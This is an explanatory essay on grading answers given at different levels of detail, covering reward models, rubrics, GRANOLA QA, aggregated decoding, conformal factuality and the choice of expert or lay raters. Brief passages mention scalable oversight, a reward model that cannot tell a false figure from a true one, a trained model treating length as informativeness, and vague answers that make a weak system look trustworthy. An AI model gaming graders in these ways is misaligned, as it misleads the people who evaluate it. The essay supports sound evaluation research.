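# Grading answers that are correct at different levels of detail

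## What it means for an answer to be correct at more than one level of detail

Questions often have more than one correct answer, because answers can give different amounts of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of Barack Obama's date of birth, for which "1961" and "4 August 1961" are both correct. Graders have to decide whether the more detailed answer deserves a higher mark, and assessors have disagreed since 1999 about how to grade dates and places. This decision matters more now that developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on such grades, because a model can learn the graders' habits.

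Explanations raise the same difficulty in a harder form. Take the question "Why does ice float?" and three answers to it:

- Answer A: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
- Answer B: Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open hexagonal lattice, which gives ice a density of about 917 kg per cubic metre, against about 1,000 for liquid water.
- Answer C: The same as B, word for word, but with 817 in place of 917.

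A is a coarse answer. It is true but doesn't specify how much less dense ice is or why. B specifies both correctly. C gives the wrong figure for ice, but it is exactly as precise as B because precision depends on how specific an answer is, regardless of whether it is true.

A grader won't find the error in C by checking whether the argument is consistent, because the false density supports the conclusion as well as the true one does. Ice with a density of 817 would still float, but with about 18 per cent of its volume above the surface instead of 8. To find the error, the grader has to know the density of ice or look it up.

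### From coarse to precise

Research papers usually call the level of detail *granularity*. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a series of sentences in which the skateboarder Tony Hawk was born in San Diego, then in California, then in the United States. The next sentences keep the United States but replace his name with "a skateboarder" and then "a sportsman". Each sentence follows from the finer one before it and gives less information. Likewise, if a finer answer B is true, the coarser answer A must also be true, but A can be true when B is false, because B adds details that may be wrong.

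Ellinger and colleagues distinguish a change in level of detail from simply adding information. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" makes the sentence more informative, but it still describes the skateboarder and the competition at the same level of detail. B does some of each. Its two densities make "less dense" more precise, and its lattice adds a cause that is missing from A. Explanations don't have fixed levels of detail the way dates have day, month and year, so one grader can see the lattice as a more precise answer to the question while another sees it as an answer to a different question, why ice is less dense.

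An answer can be so coarse that it is worthless even though it is true. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if a person could produce it from the form of the question alone, such as "Earth" in reply to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" "Because of its physical properties" is a similarly trivial answer to "Why does ice float?"

How detailed an answer should be is more contentious. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) assumes that the most informative fully correct answer is preferred unless somebody specifies otherwise, though it grants that other users or applications may call for other preferences. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) holds that the appropriate level depends on the available information, the context and the purpose of the exchange. On the first view, B is by default better than A, whoever is asking.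 On the second, which is better depends on whether, for example, a small child or a chemistry student is asking. *InFact* defends its assumption by arguing that reliable and knowledgeable models should have as much correct detail as possible. That is a reason to want a model that can give B, but it doesn't show that the model should give B to everyone.

The answerer's own knowledge matters too. Yona and colleagues imagine asking one person when another was born. A parent will give the full date, someone who knows of the person only as a celebrity may give the year or the decade, and a stranger should admit ignorance. Choosing a coarser answer in this way differs from hedging a precise one. As Ellinger and Groh observe of Albert Einstein's birth, "probably March 10, 1879" leaves it unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. "1879" has no such ambiguity. (Einstein was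 born on 14 March.)

### Disagreement over taste and failure to see an error

Suppose two raters compare answers A and B to a question about ice and prefer different ones. One thinks the asker wanted a plain reason, and the other thinks the asker wanted to understand the mechanism. Neither is wrong about ice, but they disagree about what the asker needs. If the question gives no hint of who is asking, there may be no fact that would settle the disagreement.

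B and C, by contrast, differ only in a single digit, so a rater's preference for detail, brevity or chemistry gives no reason to choose one over the other. A rater who prefers C, or calls the pair a tie, has almost certainly missed the error in C.

Real comparisons tend to be more like A against C, where both causes can affect the choice. Raters who miss the false figure will see C as equal to B and choose by taste. Those who notice it must choose between a true but less detailed answer and a fuller one that contains a falsehood. A rater who prefers detail will therefore pick C if they miss the error, and may well switch to A if they catch it. But a vote for A doesn't prove that the rater caught the error, because someone who prefers short answers would choose A without reading as far as the figure.

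*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates response style from errors in its classification of why raters disagree. Response style includes verbosity, which is the preferred amount of detail, explanation or examples, and complexity, which is the expertise an answer assumes in its reader. The other two classes are vague prompts and refusals to answer. The paper adds that raters may find an error hard to detect or may perceive its impact differently.

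That last possibility is hard to classify as either a difference in taste or an oversight. Two raters can both know that 817 is wrong, but one will treat it as a slip in a good explanation while the other considers a false number worse than no number. Instructions can reduce this disagreement about how much a mistake matters. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of rated answers from the chip company NVIDIA, direct raters to weigh the overall impact of mistakes instead of counting them. Their example is the question of who won the 2024 European football championship. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong ranks above one that gets both right but names England. By that rule, C would rank above an answer that gave the right densities but said ice floats because it is cold.

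### Five properties that graders run together

"Better" can mean at least five things. Truth is whether the answer's claims match the facts. Informativeness is how much the asker learns from a correct answer. Completeness is whether the answer covers everything the question calls for. Complexity is how much education or expertise a reader needs to understand the answer, and verbosity is how long and wordy it is for the question. The two answers in each row below differ in one property and match as closely as possible in the others.

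| What varies | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Ice has a density of 917 kg per cubic metre, and water 1,000. | Ice has a density of 817 kg per cubic metre, and water 1,000. |
| Informativeness | Ice is slightly less dense than water. | Ice is 8% less dense than water. |
| Completeness (the asker also wants to know how much of the ice shows) | Ice is less dense than water, and about a twelfth of it shows. | Ice is less dense than water, and lakes freeze from the top. |
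| Complexity | Ice floats because water swells when it freezes. | Ice floats because water's specific volume rises on solidification. |
| Verbosity | Ice is less dense than water. | The reason for this is that ice, as it happens, is less dense than water is. |

In the truth row, the two sentences share a level of detail rather than informativeness, because informativeness applies only to correct answers.

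In real answers, these properties rarely vary one at a time. B is more informative than A, but it is also longer, and the reader has to know what a hydrogen bond is to understand it. A rater who chooses A may be objecting to B's extra information, its length, or the knowledge it requires.

The field's terms do not always separate level of detail from completeness. Cohen and colleagues use "factual completeness" for how detailed and informative a correct text is, and they count an answer as highly informative if it contains either the most specific correct item or all the correct items. They do, however, distinguish three situations in which a question has several right answers. In the first, the answers differ in completeness, as when a person asked which awards Obama has received names some or all of them. In the second, they differ in verbosity, as when one answer names Canberra and another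 describes it at length. The level of detail varies only in the third, as when Obama's birthplace is given as a particular hospital, Honolulu or the United States.

Instructions to raters also combine these properties. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), which used paid online workers, defined verbosity to cover both "length and level of detail", and helpfulness to cover correctness, relevance and usefulness. A worker who found B too technical and another who found it too long would both have had to record this under verbosity.

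The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are more careful, rating complexity on its own five-point scale, from language a child under six could follow to language that requires postgraduate training. They rate verbosity on another scale, relative to the prompt (the user's question or request), so two answers of equal length can receive different scores. But an answer can score as verbose because of either repetition or rich detail, and a single scale covers both truth and completeness. On that scale, a 5 means that nothing is false and no necessary detail is missing, a 4 allows a little missing information but nothing misleading, and a 3 covers a mixture of correct and incorrect information.

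On this scale, a rater would give ice answer A a 5 or a 4, depending on whether they think the lattice is necessary. A rater who knows the density of ice would give answer C about a 3, while one who doesn't would give it a 5. Separate checkboxes for "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing" keep some of the distinction that a single score loses, but a rater can tick the first only after noticing the error.

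### How developers use the ratings

The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a rater's choice of the better one. The rater may be a lay rater, with no training in the subject, or an expert rater, who has studied it or works in it. If raters choose opposite answers and at least one of them feels strongly, the pair shows a diverging preference. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. A vote for C over a worse answer is therefore a valid label, but it doesn't show that the number 817 is correct.

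Since nobody can rate every answer that a model will ever produce, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the common Bradley–Terry form, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the probability that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

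Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If raters split evenly between two answers, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is zero. If three out of four prefer B, the gap is about 1.1. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons, so if three out of four prefer C to A, the gap is also about 1.1, whether those three missed the error or noticed it and preferred C anyway.

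The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. The RLHF Book describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. The third step is the reinforcement learning itself, in which the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives B and C the same score, this step does not favour 917 over 817.

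A rubric makes the grounds of a grade explicit. It is a written list of criteria, often with points. *Holistic* rubrics yield one overall score, while *analytic* rubrics have the grader score each criterion separately, a distinction that *Autorubric* (2026) adopts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, show how an analytic rubric can itself supply the reward, as a weighted sum:

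$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *s* the score on criterion *c<sub>k</sub>*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the ice question might give 5 points for saying that ice is less dense than water, 3 for the lattice and 2 for a correct density. A gets 5, B gets 10 and C gets 8, so C scores higher than A even though C includes a false figure and A is true but less detailed. A penalty of 4 points for any false figure would lower C's score to 4, just below A's. The weights determine how much detail adds to the score and how much an error subtracts, but the penalty works only if the grader notices the error.

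The grader can also be a large language model (LLM). Developers prompt this LLM judge to compare two answers or to score one, with or without a rubric. Much of the appeal of LLM judges is their lower cost. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says a human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more per prompt, while a model's costs under a cent.

All these arrangements assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A grader can check the density of ice in a reference book, but for a new proof or a long piece of software, the grader may be able to confirm the coarse claim and have no way to check the details unaided. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI in such cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions of the term. An early one, from 2016, concerned making good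 use of limited human oversight. The other, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), concerned supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In the ice example, a grader with no time to look up 917 has the first problem, and a grader with no book to look it up in has the second.

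## Scoring short factual answers at several levels of detail

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade. Someone looks up each answer once for a key, and a program compares every reply with that key, so nobody has to spot wrong answers themselves. Answers that are true but imprecise are harder to grade, and most keys handle them badly.

In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times for the date of birth of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. Its replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. The true date is 1 December 1958, so these three replies have the right year but the wrong day and month. If the answer key contains only the full date, an exact-match grader gives "1958" a zero, the same score it gives the three invented dates.

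Looser matching doesn't fix this. The token F1 score, a common alternative, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. Against the key "1 December 1958", the answer "1958" scores 0.5, since its only word is right but two of the key's three words are missing. The false answer "2 December 1958" scores higher, at 0.67, because it matches two of the three words.

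Adding "1958" to the list of accepted answers gives credit for the year alone, but the full date then earns the same mark, so a model gets no extra credit for giving the correct day. Human graders are more lenient than word matching, though not consistently, as the TREC-8 assessors showed in 1999. Yona and colleagues cite evaluations in which differences in level of detail account for about 10–15% of disagreements between word matching and human graders.

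### An answer key with levels

Their own remedy, from 2024, is GRANOLA QA (for "granularity of labels"). The key lists the correct answers in order, from fine to coarse. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, level 1 is the Barbican Centre, level 2 could be London and level 3 the UK. The program finds the finest level *i* that the answer matches and computes two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches at any level and 0 if it matches at none. Informativeness depends on the level:

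$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

A level 1 answer earns 1, and each step down multiplies the credit by the same fraction. An answer that matches nothing earns 0. The parameter λ sets how much detail is worth. At λ = 0, the year earns as much as the date, and at a very large λ, the scores approach those from a key that accepts only the date. This separates the two problems that the ice example combined, because the key is used to check whether a detail is true, and whoever sets λ decides how much detail is wanted.

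Yona and colleagues built their test set from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions generated from entries in the public database Wikidata using templates such as "Where was [X] born?" They dropped templates whose answers are already coarse, such as the one asking for a continent. For each remaining question, they fetched Wikidata's short descriptions of the entities in the question and the answer. They then had Google's language model PaLM 2-L write progressively coarser answers, stopping before the answers became trivial. For a question about who translated the play *Neel Darpan*, for example, the answers could include both "Michael Madhusudan Dutta" and "an Indian poet".

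About 30% of the names matched several Wikidata entries (there is a Berlin in Massachusetts and another in Maryland), and in these cases the entry with the lowest number was used. This was sometimes the wrong entry. For example, a question about the author of *Enduring Love* was paired with a description of the 2004 film instead of the book. A language model checked each description against its question, and this check removed 1,409 questions, or 9.5% of the set. After further cleaning, 12,452 questions remained, with an average of 2.9 answers each.

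The authors then checked 124 of the questions and their 358 answers by hand. Every answer was true. In 6% of cases an answer was trivial, such as "a music label" when the question asked which label represents a singer. In 9% the order was wrong, such as when "a public university" was listed as more specific than "a public university in Utah". Ellinger and Groh later worked with a more heavily cleaned version of 10,038 questions.

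The method has two limits for reuse. None of the templates has a date as its answer, so the Bils question is an illustration, not a test item. The program also still matches by word overlap, so it counts "London" as a match for "London Borough of Sutton" at an F1 of 0.40, which is a finer level than the answer states. This could cause serious errors with dates, since "22 March 1958" has an F1 of 0.5 against "1958" and might pass as a correct year. Ellinger and Groh avoid this by parsing dates into day, month, year, decade and century before comparing them.

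Writing out levels is laborious, but measuring how close an answer is in meaning to a single reference can miss answers that are correct at a coarser level. Yona and colleagues tested the similarity approach with BLEURT, a trained metric that scores how similar two texts are. Answers that matched the finest reference averaged 0.83, those correct only at a coarser level averaged 0.28, and wrong answers averaged 0.26, so the scores barely separated coarser correct answers from wrong ones. For example, BLEURT scored "London" at 0.06 as the location of Battersea Park because the reference was "Battersea".

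### When the coarse answer scores more

Suppose someone, or some model, must choose between a precise answer and the next coarser one. Call the probabilities that each is correct *p*<sub>fine</sub> and *p*<sub>coarse</sub>. A date with the right year and the wrong day earns nothing, so the precise answer has an expected informativeness of *p*<sub>fine</sub>. The coarse answer's is *p*<sub>coarse</sub> × e<sup>−λ</sup>. The coarse answer is therefore the better choice when

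$$\frac{p_{\text{fine}}}{p_{\text{coarse}}} < e^{-\lambda}$$

A date can be right only if its year is right, so the ratio on the left is the probability that the date is right given that the year is right.

Suppose someone is 30% sure of a date and 90% sure of the year. With λ = ln 2, a step down in detail halves the credit, so the year has an expected score of 0.45, against 0.30 for the date. With λ = ln 4, a step down leaves a quarter of the credit, so the year's expected score falls to 0.225 and the date has the higher expected score, even though it is probably wrong. The two expected scores are equal at λ = ln 3, because the date is a third as likely to be right as the year. If the key accepts only the date, the year always scores 0, so the best strategy is always to guess a date.

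The formula's scores depend awkwardly on how many levels the key happens to contain. If the key's author adds "December 1958" between the date and the year, the year drops from level 2 to level 3. At λ = ln 2, the year's expected score then falls from 0.45 to 0.225, below the date's score, even though the facts and the asker's needs are the same.

Ellinger and Groh avoid this problem by basing credit on how far an answer narrows the possibilities. They treat a 1,000-year window as knowing nothing and measure progress towards a single day on a logarithmic scale. A day earns 1, a year about 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18, whether or not the key lists a month. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, do something similar by counting the people in Wikidata who fit a description. Of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England,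 so "born in London" scores 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Both measures make the simplifying assumption that every day or person is equally likely, and neither accounts for what a particular asker needs, so a year of birth earns partial credit even when the asker needs the full date for a passport application.

GRANOLA's informativeness score also lacks a penalty for errors. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing never costs anything. Ellinger and Groh subtract a point for a wrong answer. If *w* is the credit for a correct coarse answer and *c* the penalty, the condition for preferring the coarse answer becomes

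$$\frac{p_{\text{fine}}}{p_{\text{coarse}}} < \frac{w + c}{1 + c}$$

With *c* = 0, this is the earlier rule. With *c* = 1 and *w* = 1/4, where the date was previously the better answer, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.625 and the year is now clearly better. The penalty also makes it better in some cases not to answer. With the same penalty and *w* = 1/2, a coarse answer is worth giving only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

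### What people do when they are unsure

In a 1995 psychology paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster treated the precision of an estimate as a compromise between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, participants ranked estimates in order of preference, which is similar to what raters do today with preference pairs.

Morris Goldsmith and Asher Koriat proposed that people report the most precise answer that meets some minimum level of confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, added a second minimum, for informativeness. Someone who knows a fair amount can usually find a level of detail that satisfies both, but someone who is sure only of the century can't if "the nineteenth century" feels too vague to be worth saying and any particular year is too doubtful. Respondents in this position often gave the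 more precise answer despite their low confidence in it, even though they were free to choose any level of detail. When "don't know" was available, they could give that answer instead.

This differs from the λ rule, which sets no minimum for confidence or informativeness. At λ = ln 2, a person who is 4% sure of the year and 1% sure of the date should say the year, for an expected score of 0.02, though few people would bother to answer. The error penalty brings the scoring closer to human practice by setting a minimum for confidence, but it still sets none for informativeness.

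The experiments also suggest that an over-precise answer is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. The person may know the answer is doubtful but think a vaguer one would be useless. A grader who sees only a wrong date can't tell whether the person was overconfident.

### Decoding with response aggregation

Decoding is the procedure for getting an answer out of a trained model. The Bils replies suggest that ordinary decoding can hide what a model knows, since the three false dates agree on a true year. Yona and colleagues' method, decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), tries to recover it:

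1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness that its replies can differ.
2. Give all the replies to a language model, and ask for the most specific answer consistent with every one of them.
3. If the replies have nothing meaningful in common, return "I don't know".

In a worked example from the instructions for the second step, the replies Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin should yield "Germany", even though Hamburg is the most frequent. An older method, self-consistency, picks the most frequent reply instead, so its answer is never coarser than the replies it started with. Drawing more samples or increasing the randomness makes the replies more varied and the final answer coarser.

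Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2. They scored each method twice, once against the finest reference alone and once against all levels. Counting the coarser levels raised accuracy by only about 5 points for ordinary decoding, because the models rarely gave coarse answers. With aggregation, it raised accuracy by close to 20 points. The replies from the smaller model, PaLM 2-M, divided roughly as follows.

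| Method | Wrong | Correct but coarse | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompts that allow "I don't know" | 35–37% | 5% | up to 20% |
| DRAG | 35–37% | 20% | 7% |

The larger PaLM 2-L showed the same pattern. Allowing "I don't know" cut its errors from 42% to 31%, but 17% of its replies were then refusals. With DRAG, 6% of its replies were refusals and 16% were correct but coarse answers. Accuracy against the finest reference fell steeply as the subjects' Wikipedia pages drew fewer readers. With DRAG, though, accuracy stopped falling when a match with a reference at any level counted, so the model could still give correct coarser answers about obscure subjects.

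The headline figure doesn't show that DRAG gives fewer precise and correct answers than ordinary decoding. Subtracting the columns from 100 leaves about 37% for DRAG and about 45% for ordinary decoding, so DRAG seems to have made some answers less precise that were already right. On these rounded figures, DRAG is more informative only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as a precise one.

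Newer tests show that the method also needs a capable model. Ellinger and Groh ran it in November 2026 on four current open models, with 20 samples per question about when and where famous people were born and died. It improved their penalised score in six of eight combinations of model and subject. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on dates rose from 61% to 71%. But accuracy on dates fell from 38% to 23% for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3, and from 14% to 9% for the smaller LFM2.5. Some of LFM2.5's outputs repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the sampled answers.

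### Are coarse answers too easy?

Yona and colleagues raise the objection to their own method that coarse answers are easier to guess. Someone who has never heard of a person with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" when asked where that person was born and will often be right, but guessing the city is much harder. Part of the 20-point gain may therefore reflect good guesses rather than knowledge that ordinary scoring missed.

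Giving coarse answers less credit reduces the reward for guessing but never removes it. An error penalty discourages guessing more. With a credit of 1/2 and a penalty of 1, guessing "Russia" raises the expected score only if such guesses are right more than two times in three. The ban on trivial answers does not exclude "Russia", because it covers only what someone could say from the template alone, and "Russia" depends on the name. Yona and colleagues suggest asking for reasoning or evidence along with the answer, which would expose some guesses but take longer to grade than a quick comparison with a key.

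A more direct check is to test how well an uninformed answer does. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with generic replies such as "an author". They ranked a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, and between two correct answers they preferred the more specific one. The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training, partly because this ranking puts a correct but nearly empty answer above any wrong one. The result also suggests that accuracy at any level of detail means little without a baseline.

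The seriousness of the objection depends on what the grade is for. A reliable guess is good enough for a person who wants to know roughly where someone comes from, but a developer who wants to know what a model has stored needs to subtract the score that guessing alone would get.

### Training models on levels of detail

Developers can use an answer key with levels for training as well as testing. In *InFact* (2025), Cohen and colleagues trained on 1,000 questions from GRANOLA QA and 1,000 from each of two collections of questions with several right answers, QAMPARI and RoMEQA. For the last two, they built levels by counting correct items. A single item is the coarsest answer, followed by all the pairs, then the triplets, and so on up to the full list, which is the finest. Two-thirds of the training questions are therefore about completeness rather than level of detail. The average question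 has 8.9 levels, compared with GRANOLA's 2.9.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question. If the answer is correct but not at the finest level, Cohen and colleagues train the model on an answer one level finer. If it is wrong, they train it to say that it doesn't know. In the second stage they use a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{j} & \text{if the answer is correct at level } j \\ 0 & \text{if the model declines to answer} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

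The square root makes credit fall slowly. A level 2 answer earns 0.71 and a level 9 answer earns 0.33, whereas GRANOLA's formula at λ = ln 2 would give level 9 about 0.004. Cohen and colleagues trained most of their models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

On GRANOLA QA, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness from 53.4% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning the same model only on the most detailed answers raised accuracy to 71.5% and informativeness to 58.0%, so using several levels of detail improved both further. Cohen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and informativeness can improve together.

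The results on other question sets are less favorable. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, training raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 28.9% to 61.7%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 28.9% to 21.5%. The trained model therefore attempted only about a third of the questions (21.5 / 61.7). It lost roughly a quarter of its correct answers but avoided a much larger number of wrong ones, a trade-off that may be worthwhile.

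The authors also examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. In 84% of them, the original model had been wrong too. In 13%, the new answer was much longer than the old one, and the authors suspect the model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

Training on more specific answers from the key also risks teaching the model to state details it hasn't learned. Ellinger and Groh set their targets from the model's own replies instead. They sampled 20 answers to each question and trained the model on the most specific value that at least 16 of those answers shared. If there was no such value, they trained it to answer that it didn't know.

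The results varied by model. Cutting every one of Ministral's dates back to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, because many of its wrong dates had the right year. The trained version was slightly less accurate, at 70%, but kept more detail where it could, and its average score with the error penalty was 0.30, against 0.15 for the blanket cut. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest model tested, the blanket cut did better, scoring 0.30 against 0.16 for the trained version, though the best cut was chosen after seeing the test results, which gives it an advantage. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. A model that has thoroughly learned a false date will repeat it 20 times out of 20, and this method will then train it to keep doing so.

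### Retreating to a less specific claim until the error rate is low enough

None of these methods guarantees a particular error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents one that does, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The paper's example is Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A model that names the wrong farm could still be correct by answering "Hodgenville" instead or, failing that, "Kentucky". The problem is deciding how specific a model's answers should be when nobody is there to check them.

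The procedure starts with a set of questions whose answers people have checked. For each question, it finds the smallest retreat that makes the answer true and keeps every vaguer version true. It then sorts these retreats by size and picks one large enough for most of the questions. With 25 questions and a target error rate of 20%, (25 + 1) × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21, so the procedure picks the 21st smallest retreat. On new questions of the same kind, this retreat gives a correct answer at least 80% of the time on average.

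Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4 by splitting its answers into separate claims and deleting the ones that rarely reappeared when they asked again. For short biographies, this raised the share of answers free of false claims from under a third to about 80%, but removed about half the claims. On Natural Questions, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims.

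The guarantee holds only on average, and only for questions like those in the checked set. It doesn't ensure that the answer will still be useful, because backing off far enough leaves no answer. It also depends on the people who did the checking, since the mathematics works for any definition of "correct", including a careless rater's. If the checkers miss false details, the method guarantees only a low rate of the errors they would have noticed. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive mistakes in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies and labelled their own data instead.

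Deleting claims is a crude way to make an answer less specific. In one example, GPT-4 gives the journalist Michael Valpy's full date and place of birth, and the filtered version drops both instead of keeping the year. If a short answer makes only one claim, deleting that claim leaves no answer. In a chain of reasoning, deleting a step can also leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

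In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) rewrite answers as less specific claims. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small Llama model, started with the most frequent answer, and added its nearest neighbours in stages. For the date of Brexit, if "2020" is the most frequent answer, "2019" is added before "2016", even if "2016" appeared in more samples. GPT-4o then wrote a claim covering each group, and a calibration step determined how large the group had to be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard short questions from OpenAI, the accuracy of the rewritten claims stayed within the guaranteed range. Asking the small model to be less specific worked poorly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

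One of their examples shows the weakness of this approach. As the required confidence rose, their trained rewriter changed Miguel Díaz's birth date from 8 May 1994 to the year 1994, and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Jiang and colleagues had changed the grading instructions so that coarse answers wouldn't be marked down. This is reasonable for "1994", but it leaves nothing to prevent answers that give almost no information. In Ackerman and Goldsmith's terms, the method sets a minimum for confidence but none for informativeness.

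Later methods also measure how much information is lost when answers become less specific. Goren and colleagues split a long answer into claims, have the model write a series of coarser versions of each doubtful one, and keep the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold. They plot the share of false claims against the share of information retained. Replacing doubtful claims did better than deleting them for all five models they tested, lowering the average error along this curve by 21% on biographies and 13% on a broader set of topics. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that a weak system could look trustworthy by being vague, and recommends always reporting how much specificity remains alongside how much of the text is supported.

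### How current benchmarks treat dates, places and numbers

Most of today's widely used short-answer tests instead keep a single reference answer and word the question to show how precise the answer should be. The rules for SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), required question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met would allow both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm, so writers had to ask "which city" or "which company".

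Despite these rules, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found dates in the key that were more or less specific than the question asked for when they cleaned the set down to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. The original grading instructions also required numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure, and repeated runs of the automatic grader disagreed about near misses, such as 180 stars an hour where the key gave 200. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with explicit ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, which is 33.7738, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts, so "33.8" passes and "34" fails. Introducing the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

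Specifying the level of detail in the question prevents most disputes over which level is best. But graders then can't see whether a model can choose a sensible level itself, as it must when a user just asks "when?"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also states the required format, but has a separate grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct. The paper's index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for a partially correct answer or a refusal. Ellinger and Groh count an answer as wrong if it is more detailed than the reference answer, arguing that nobody can verify the extra detail from the key.

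These choices lead to different advice for the same answerer. The next table shows the expected score per question for someone who is 30% sure of the date and 90% sure of the year. The year counts as level 2, and as "partially correct" where that grade exists.

| Scoring rule | Full date | Year | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-only key | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = ln 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |
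| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = ln 4 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues' reward | −0.40 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Ellinger and Groh's utility | −0.40 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues' index | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the last row, answering with the year earns nothing if right and loses a point if wrong, so refusing is always at least as good as giving a coarse answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

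## Choosing raters: what experts and lay people reward and what they miss

Answer keys work for dates and places because someone can look up each answer in advance. Nobody can list every acceptable explanation of why ice floats, so someone has to read and judge each one. Developers can hire many lay raters cheaply or pay more for experts. The two groups may want different amounts of detail and notice different false details.

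In research on this question, "expert" can mean a law professor, a dietitian, someone with a bachelor's degree in the subject, someone with a master's degree in any subject, or the researchers who ran the study. These people have different advantages over a lay rater. A chemist may know the density of ice without looking it up, while a careful reader with a history degree may only be more likely than a lay rater to look it up.

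### The reasons raters give

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked or taught in it. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one of which is for simple explanations. Reddit users wrote some of the answers, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others. The experts made 260 judgments and justified each in a paragraph.

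The researchers then took 50 of these justifications, along with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier system that searched the web for its answers. They recorded which of nine properties each justification mentioned and which ones decided the choice. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for experts 12 times and for crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers were more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or specific. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups.

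One expert objected to an answer about blood clots because it said blood thinners break clots down, which they can't do. WebGPT's crowd workers generally checked facts against documents supplied with the question, and these documents covered only part of each answer.

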